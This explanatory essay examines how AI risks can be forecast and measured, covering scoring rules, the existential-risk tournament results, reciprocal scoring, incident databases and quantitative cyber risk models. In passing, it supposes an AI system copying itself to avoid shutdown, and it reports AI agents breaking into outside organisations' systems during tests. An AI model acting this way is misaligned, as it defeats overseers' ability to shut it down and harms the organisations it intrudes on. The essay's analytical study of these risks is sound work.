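The instructions for language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) list two components of the Brier score. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The other is resolution, the extent to which events that happen are given higher probabilities than events that don't. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to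 carry an umbrella.

### Why the rules fail for extinction

If AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or pay the forecasters. A forecaster who cares only about their score therefore does best by reporting a probability of zero, even if they think the risk is 50%. They can be penalized only if humanity survives, so if they believe the probability of extinction is *q* and report *p*, their expected Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0 whatever *q* is.

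Forecasts of recoverable harms can be scored, because even after a global catastrophe the survivors could grade them. Forecasts of permanent disempowerment are harder to classify. People would still be alive, but they could hardly know that their loss of power was permanent, and AI systems might control any prize money for accurate forecasts.

The long wait also prevents most of the people who made forecasts about 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament from learning from their mistakes, because they will be dead by then. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that these cover questions about 2024 and 2030.

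If humanity survives to 2100, even forecasters who live to see it will learn little about whether 0.4% or 3% was the better estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by then. Those figures are close to the tournament's medians for superforecasters and AI experts, respectively.

| Rule and outcome | Score for 0.4% | Score for 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, no extinction | 0.000016 | 0.0009 |
| Brier, extinction | 0.992 | 0.941 |
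| Logarithmic, no extinction | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Logarithmic, extinction | 5.52 | 3.51 |

If there is no extinction, the lower forecast gets the better score, but the outcome is only weak evidence for that forecast. The first person gave survival a 99.6% chance and the second gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other, is therefore 99.6/97, or about 1.03. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour the lower one by 50.7% to 49.3%.

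Several independent non-events would be stronger evidence, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 113 of them, from ln(20) / ln(0.996/0.97). Humanity would have to survive 113 separate dangers of extinction, each with the same two forecasts. If 3% were the right figure for each danger, the chance of surviving them all would be about 3%.

Survival would be stronger evidence against higher forecasts. The sceptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study ended at 0.12% and 20%, so each non-event would favour the sceptics' forecast by 1.25 to 1, and about 14 would be enough. A single non-event would favour 0.4% over 99.9% by nearly 1,000 to 1. Survival past a given date can therefore discredit a near-certain forecast of catastrophe by then.

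The Brier rule also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities, even when someone can pay them. Suppose a perfect score earns $1,000 and the worst possible score earns nothing. Someone who thinks the probability is 3% but reports 0.4% loses, on average, (0.03 − 0.004)² of the prize, or about 68 cents.

### The tournament questions that have been answered

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. In September 2025, the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which graded participants on 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the results are scores that language models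 reached on standard tests.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

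Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, far more than survival to 2100 would favour either side. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that exaggerates the evidence because faster AI progress in general would raise performance on all four. The results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

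Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts had also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and superforecasters had expected 32 times as much. So experts' higher expectations for technology made their forecasts more accurate than superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

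Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat either a simple formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

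Those formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success is weak evidence that they can estimate the risk of extinction, because a formula that always predicts no change would be right about extinction every time until it happened.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were about as worried as the others. The two kinds of question may require largely different skills. But the test was also small, and most of its 38 questions were not about AI, so someone could have scored well by being right about other topics, such as hydrogen.

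The results weaken any estimate that relies on slow progress in AI. They don't show that the experts' 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the two groups also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction at only 1% even when they assumed transformative AI by 2070, so a superforecaster who had underestimated the speed of progress could correct that mistake and still give a much lower figure than the experts.

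More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

Researchers who can't wait for an outcome can grade forecasters against each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. The organiser can pay it as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

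The method relies on each person expecting the other team to look for the truth. For someone who has studied the question, their own conclusion is a good guide to what other careful people will conclude. But this reasoning can fail. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer.

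Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answers stop being stable if the others know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same figure. They propose large teams because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore that information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping membership anonymous to discourage friends on opposite teams from agreeing on answers.

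They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. A second group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that a random draw would decide who won.

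The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.40), and both did significantly better than the control group. On a second measure, based on the whole range of values each person thought possible, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, at −0.61 against −0.51 (*p* = 0.03).

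So people can forecast about as well when their reward depends on other forecasters as when it depends on the outcome, at least on questions like these. All ten questions were about the next few weeks, and participants had past data for each. A sensible panel would be fairly close to the truth, so predicting the panel was almost the same task as predicting the outcome. Nobody knows whether a panel would also be close to the truth about extinction by 2100.

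In a second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no sudden change of policy and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Together they expected the greatest benefit from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

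But their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported nearly 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement about the policies didn't mean they understood how bad the pandemic would be.

This illustrates the main objection to reciprocal scoring, that it rewards errors everyone shares. In their mathematical argument for the method, Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth. If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, both teams will reach the same wrong answer and win their prizes. Someone who correctly sees that everybody else is wrong will do worse than someone who doesn't. This matters for AI because forecasters have mostly read the same few reports. If a concerned expert had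 to predict the sceptics' median in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the winning answer would be 0.12%, whatever the risk really is.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. They would trust it only where it has been shown to reduce random variation or bias in the estimates, or to help predict things that researchers can check. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

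Such feedback can reveal that people misjudge what others think. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. Their own forecasts were extreme for the long range but not for the short range. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. Anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only in later decades would also make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones, but that expectation doesn't explain why these participants misjudged other people's opinions.

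### Choosing early indicators

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change someone's estimate for 2100. A useful event must have a real chance of going either way, and its outcome must change the estimate enough to matter. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 1%. If an event is 50% likely, and would raise the estimate to 1.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't, learning the outcome moves the estimate by half a percentage point either way. A more dramatic event might raise the estimate to 20%, but if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, learning the outcome moves the estimate by only about 0.04 points on average.

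McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Conditional Trees* to choose questions about AI. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that each make a final outcome more or less likely. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually at several dates before 2100, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate.

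The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much learning the answer would be expected to change a person's estimate of the probability of extinction. They also expressed this as a share of the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning whether extinction will happen.

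They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

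The best question, which reached 6.3% of the maximum, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. The next best, at 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take away people's rights by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions reached only 0.28%.

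The interviews therefore produced much better questions, but even the best would remove very little of the uncertainty. The ratings are also rough, because they came from eight people who spent no more than a minute on some of the forecasts. The ratings measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions resolve.

### When both sides would react in the same way

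An indicator can inform both sides of a disagreement without bringing them closer together. Suppose both of Rosenberg and colleagues' groups think that testers are five times as likely to catch an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If testers catch one, both groups should multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. The sceptics' probability then rises from 0.12% to 0.6%, and the concerned participants' rises from 20% to 56%. The ratio between the groups' odds stays the same, while the gap in percentage points almost triples.

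The discovery might still help an outsider decide which group to trust. If its chance is 50% when a catastrophe is coming and 10% when one isn't, the concerned group would have given it a probability of 18% and the sceptics 10%, so it favours the concerned group by a likelihood ratio of 1.8. An event that both groups had thought equally likely would give no reason to prefer either. For example, both groups expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, so seeing this happen would hardly show which group was right about the danger.

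Indicators can also fail because the two sides care about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned group without affecting the sceptics. Questions on many popular subjects, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, were not very informative to either group.

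This limits what governments can learn from the indicators they are most likely to watch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends deciding in advance which developments should prompt a change of plan. Its examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but would do less to settle whether powerful AI leads to catastrophe, which is where the two groups disagree most.

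Forecasters can still write down now how much each answer would change their estimate, as McCaslin and colleagues' participants did. When the answers are known in 2030, others can check whether the forecasters changed their estimates as they said they would. Someone who said a discovery would triple their estimate, but leaves it unchanged after the discovery, will need to explain why.

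## Estimating AI harms from which humanity recovers

Frauds and software failures happen every day, so forecasters can compare their predictions with the results and improve. The FBI, for example, totals the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report each year. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the FBI's totals for later years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach $87 billion in 2031. So the median expert expects growth to slow even if AI progresses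 rapidly.

The FBI total is a poor measure of harm from AI, though, because it leaves out unreported crimes and includes many crimes that did not involve AI.

### Which harms reach the record

Researchers often use the AI Incident Database to count AI harms. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A harm has to pass several filters to get in, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

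The losses at each filter compound. If half the cases of one kind of harm pass each of the six filters, the database will contain 1.6% of them. If nine in ten cases of another kind pass each filter, it will contain 53%. The second kind will then look 34 times as common as the first, even if both happen equally often.

AI incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims who complain loudly. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, the databases rely on media coverage and so contain too many cases involving large companies from English-speaking countries. Slow harms are the least likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on AI, or subtle persuasion by it, rarely produces a single event that anyone would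 report.

Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI, points out that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, so the count can rise when the harm does not. As AI becomes routine, journalists may lose interest in ordinary failures, and the count could fall while the harm grows. Companies' own figures mix harms that happened with harms the companies prevented, because they include banned accounts and removed content.

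Turning a count of incidents into a rate also requires knowing how much AI is used, just as an insurer needs to know how many people drive as well as how many crash. If incidents doubled in a year when the use of AI tripled, each use would have become safer on average, even though the total harm had grown.

Compulsory reporting would help with some of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, mostly without much detail. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers would have developers report the chain of events behind each serious incident to the authorities, as far as they can reconstruct it. This would get more known incidents recorded, but it would do little for harms that nobody detects or connects with AI.

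### When the record goes out of date

Even a complete record may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems while being tested by their developers. Almost no such cases had been recorded before, and then there were several within months.

Suppose a database shows no such intrusions for three years and then four in six months. Dividing the four cases by three and a half years gives about one a year, while using only the last six months gives eight a year. The second figure better describes recent systems, but it is based on only four events. If the true rate was constant over those six months, the usual 90% interval for it runs from about three to 18 a year.

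The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. More capable agents could raise it, and it could fall sharply if companies tighten their tests in response. The cases may not be independent either, since a few companies run most of the tests and may make the same mistakes.

In 2025, a forecaster would have had almost no past cases of these intrusions to work from, much as there are none for existential catastrophe. But unlike with existential catastrophe, the forecaster could find out within a year that a low estimate was wrong and correct it.

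### How much of the harm to blame on AI

Estimating how much harm AI caused requires estimating what would have happened without it. A gang that uses a chatbot to write scam emails, for example, might have succeeded anyway with emails it wrote itself.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such difficulties. Participants noted that public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, researchers will also run out of AI-free attacks to use as a comparison. They may then have to rely on uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

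The FBI forecasts avoid part of this problem by comparing two futures. The median expert's figure for 2031 is $24 billion higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. That difference is an estimate of what faster progress would add, not of AI's whole contribution, because criminals would have AI in both futures.

People also disagree about whether to subtract the benefits. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes an expert who imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, losing a year's work because of AI. The expert counted this as more than $1 million of damage, even if the rest of society gains. The lost income would total $10 million. But the designers' former clients may have saved about as much, so the net loss might be close to zero. Both estimates could be correct, so a question about economic harm has to specify whether to subtract the benefits.

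The larger a harm is, the harder it is to decide whether AI caused it. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were large risks in their own right. Two people could expect the same war for the same reasons and still disagree about whether to count it as a harm from AI.

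### Building a risk model

Researchers who can't count a harm directly can try to calculate it with a risk model, which quantifies each step from a source of danger to the harm to work out how often the harm occurs and how large it is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, criticize most published attempts to estimate AI risk for measuring only what systems can do. Nobody can tell from a high score on a hacking test how many criminals will use the system or how much their victims will lose. Such scores belong at the start of a risk model, and the result should be in units of harm.

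Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. The basic equation is:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories gave 560 combinations, with attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. They discarded implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured those that had been common in the past. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), develops nine such scenarios into full models. Because the scenarios are based on familiar attacks,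 the models could miss a new kind of attack that AI makes possible, but Murray and colleagues think this is acceptable when looking only 12 months ahead.

They then divide each attack into steps. To hold a small firm's data to ransom, for example, criminals have to get into its network, run their own software there, gain administrator access and collect the files. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but they restrict the model to one way of carrying out the attack. An expert estimating a broad step such as "getting in" can allow for methods that nobody has listed.

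Next, they estimate every quantity as it would be without AI, using past cases and statistics. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, they changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. They had raised the chance of running malicious software from 50% to 85%, which he said was probably a little high, suggesting 60%. They had cut the chance of collecting the files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that this step would not hold attackers back much. He objected in the right direction all three times. But he was only one expert, he knew to look for mistakes, and his objection to the number that was 35 points too high was mild.

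The method differs most from ordinary insurance work in how it accounts for AI. There is little direct evidence of how much AI helps at each step, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack with an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They then connect the estimates into a curve that relates benchmark scores to probabilities. Researchers can use a new system's score to estimate its risk without questioning the experts again.

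The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, and then revise them privately. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybercrime.

Murray and colleagues have therefore also asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its estimates with those of two groups of human experts, and the estimates followed much the same trends as those of one group. Jackson and colleagues think this approach could be circular, because it relies on AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are.

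Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to find the range of results. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each round from the same expert, so that they don't combine one person's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers.

### A worked example

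The values below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose experts agree on them for one type of attack, and are 90% confident that each true value lies between the low and the high.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 50 | 125 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $40 million | $320 million |

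Multiplying the central values gives 50 × 2% × $40 million, or $40 million a year. The three low values multiply to $0.5 million, and the three high values to $3.2 billion. That range is too wide if the quantities are independent, because all three are unlikely to be near the same end of their ranges.

In this example, each high value is as many times above the central value as the low value is below it: 2.5 times for attempts, 4 times for success and 8 times for damage. This suits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. When independent lognormal quantities are multiplied, the widths of their ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

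√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 8)²) ≈ 2.66

Since *e*^2.66 is about 14.3, the 90% interval runs from $40 million divided by 14.3 to $40 million times 14.3, or roughly $3 million to $570 million.

The $40 million is the median. The mean is about $148 million, because the possible losses extend much further above the median than below it. An insurer that charged only enough to cover $40 million would expect to lose money.

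The interval describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so the loss in a single year can fall well outside it. Even if the central values were exactly right, there would be a 36% chance (0.98^50) that all 50 attempts failed and nobody lost anything. Someone who saw a year without losses could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model was wrong.

The calculation also helps researchers decide what to study. If they knew the damage per success exactly, the interval would shrink to between about $8 million and $210 million. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would hardly help, since the interval would still run from about $3 million to $490 million.

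Suppose the 2% comes from four steps with chances of 50%, 40%, 25% and 40%. If AI makes each step a fifth more likely to succeed, the overall chance roughly doubles to 4.1%, and the central estimate of yearly harm rises from $40 million to $83 million. Defenders could roughly cancel this increase by halving the attackers' chances at just one step.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Most present models describe one likely attack on defences that never change, which workshop participants considered one of the models' main weaknesses. A real attack may last for weeks while each side reacts to the other, and both sides change their methods from month to month. Modellers could include these reactions, but they would then have to estimate how quickly defenders respond, which is another quantity with little data behind it. The alternative is to rebuild the models often, but participants doubted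 that the field has enough money or people to do so.

Correlation between quantities is another problem. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45, so most modellers assume the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too.

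In the worked example, if the three quantities rose and fell together perfectly, the top of the interval would be $3.2 billion instead of $570 million, and the mean would be about $1.4 billion instead of $148 million. The central estimate would be $40 million either way. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, very large events cause much of the harm.

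Researchers also don't know how much of the danger their scenarios cover. Nine detailed models of cyberattacks leave out every other kind of attack, which is why workshop participants suggested treating many present estimates as lower bounds. Lower bounds are good enough for finding the weakest point in a defence, but a regulator can't use them to establish that the total harm will stay below some limit.

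Adding more detail to a model may not help. Participants were sceptical of elaborate models built on sparse data, because they look precise while their results depend heavily on guesses. Several simple models with different assumptions may be more useful. If the same safeguard prevents the most harm in all of them, the differences between their dollar estimates matter less.

Testing a whole risk model against real events is difficult even for cyberattacks, because sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. Researchers can still test parts of the model. If experts estimate that an AI system doubles a novice's chance of completing a particular step, an uplift study can check that figure. Murray and colleagues add that a large predicted effect should be visible in ordinary crime statistics. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, the model needs review.

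Some of the problems the workshop identified are institutional. Companies hold much of the best data on how criminals use their systems, but they may fear lawsuits or bad publicity if they share it, so participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also thought that an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it. Murray and three co-authors work at SaferAI, which developed the six-step method, so this list of weaknesses comes partly from the method's own developer.

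Nobody has used the method successfully on harms that build up gradually across a society, such as disruption of the labour market. These harms have no single attack to divide into steps, so Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for them.

### Harms with no common unit

Damage to trust or democracy is even harder to estimate, because people don't agree on how to measure it. One option is to ask experts to rate very different harms on a single scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study that did this with 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously several times and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

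The organisers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, including fraud, false information, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. For each kind they knew about, experts estimated how severe the harm would be by September 2030 by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as privacy and democratic norms.

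The experts judged that 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk were at least 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm within the five years if nobody adopted further safeguards. Their highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When they assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates were still above 10% for five kinds, and none fell below 5%.

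The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here, at a million deaths, than in the forecasting studies, where a global catastrophe kills over 800 million people. The financial threshold is in some respects even lower. The organisers originally set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. If experts added up losses over the whole period, ordinary crime costing $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe by the end.

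The harms within each level also differ in severity. The top level puts "authoritarian lock-in" beside a million deaths, though according to the study it might belong closer to 100 million. A regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, while humanity could recover from a financial loss of $100 billion. Because a single percentage can cover both, two experts who give 15% may be worried about completely different harms.

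The way the organisers chose and questioned the experts may have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each kind of risk, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, where they may worry most. They also had to spread 100 points over five levels, and some may have put a few points on every level, which would help explain why no average fell below 5%.

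These percentages alone don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they would all happen in the same circumstances, it would be 10%. The study did not collect estimates of the combined probability, and its categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

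Forecasters can also estimate a harm that has no unit by forecasting an existing index. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are in that class now. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the other eight will have joined them.

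People will be able to settle this question, which is an advantage over asking about "damage to democratic norms". But it counts only countries that change class, so if elections became less fair in all eight and none changed class, the forecast would record no harm.

### Two sizes of AI harm

The same survey asked about two sizes of harm, the smaller being an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

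The death threshold in that definition is much easier to reach than the cost threshold. A bad train crash can kill 50 people, but very few accidents have ever cost $100 billion. Most of the 62% therefore probably comes from the death threshold, so it should not be quoted as the chance of a $100 billion disaster.

Both groups thought that if such an event ever happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, this gives about a 16% chance of an event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. The two results are hard to reconcile. The difference may be partly because the Delphi scale included harms to rights and democracy, and because the study reported averages, which a few very worried people can raise, whereas the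 institute reported medians.

The larger harm was a global catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table shows the median expert's probabilities.

| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts think rapid progress would make such a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, mainly because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. Some expect smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about this argument from warning shots.

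Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about the smaller harm than they did about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2050 was 37 times the superforecasters'. For a harmful event by the same year, the superforecasters' figure is slightly higher than the experts'. Both figures are above 50%, which limits the ratio between them, so odds are a fairer comparison. Even so, the superforecasters' odds are only 1.4 times the experts'.

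One explanation for the agreement is that the smaller harm could come from familiar kinds of events. People know how often power grids fail and how much damage cyberattacks do, so both groups can start from similar past cases and estimate how much AI will add. For extinction, they have to choose between reference classes that give very different estimates. But the two surveys were four years apart and questioned different people. Some of the agreement may reflect what everyone has learned about AI since 2022.

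The experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 16% for an event of this size by 2031, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply about 18%. Because these probabilities are so close, such an event would give almost no reason to trust one group over the other about extinction.

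## Estimating how long a disaster would delay civilisation

The lasting effect of a global catastrophe caused by AI would depend on whether the survivors rebuilt civilisation and how long it took them, which could be a generation or a thousand years. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance that the disaster happens, the chance that humanity never recovers from it, and the length of the delay if humanity does recover.

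Two disasters can have the same expected delay without being equally dangerous. A 2% chance of losing 500 years and a 10% chance of losing 100 years both give an expected delay of ten years, but the first disaster is probably more dangerous, because whatever could hold humanity back for 500 years might hold it back for good. If humanity never recovers, the delay never ends. Even a tiny chance of this makes the average infinite, so forecasters can average the delay only over cases in which humanity recovers.

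### What counts as a delay

Estimating a delay requires a measure of progress and an account of what would have happened without the disaster. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year until a disaster destroys a fifth of its output. If growth then resumes at 2%, output returns to its old level after about 11 years. But output would have kept growing during those years without the disaster, so the economy stays about 11 years behind permanently.

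If people rebuild at 4% a year instead, output catches up with its original path after about 11.5 years, and no delay remains. If growth slows permanently to 1%, the delay keeps lengthening, and a century after the disaster it is about 61 years. An economist writing soon after the disaster could measure the lost output but would have to guess which growth rate would last.

The Black Death shows that the estimated delay depends on how progress is measured. England did not regain its pre-plague population until about the early 17th century, so by that measure the plague delayed it by more than two centuries. But labour became scarce and surviving workers earned higher wages, so by income per person the plague looks more like an advance.

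Nearly 700 years later, economic historians still disagree about whether the Black Death delayed Europe's progress or hastened it. Some think that high wages encouraged labour-saving tools, weakened serfdom and helped north-western Europe grow rich sooner. Others point out that the plague also struck Spain and Egypt, which did not industrialise early, and that landlords in eastern Europe later tightened serfdom.

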